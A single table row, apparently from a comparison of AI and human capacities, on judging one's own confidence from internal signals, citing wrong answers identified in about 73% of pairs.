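| Answering without knowledge | Judging one's own confidence | Reading internal signals | Wrong answer identified in about 73% of pairs | Partly; confidence is an imperfect guide in people too |
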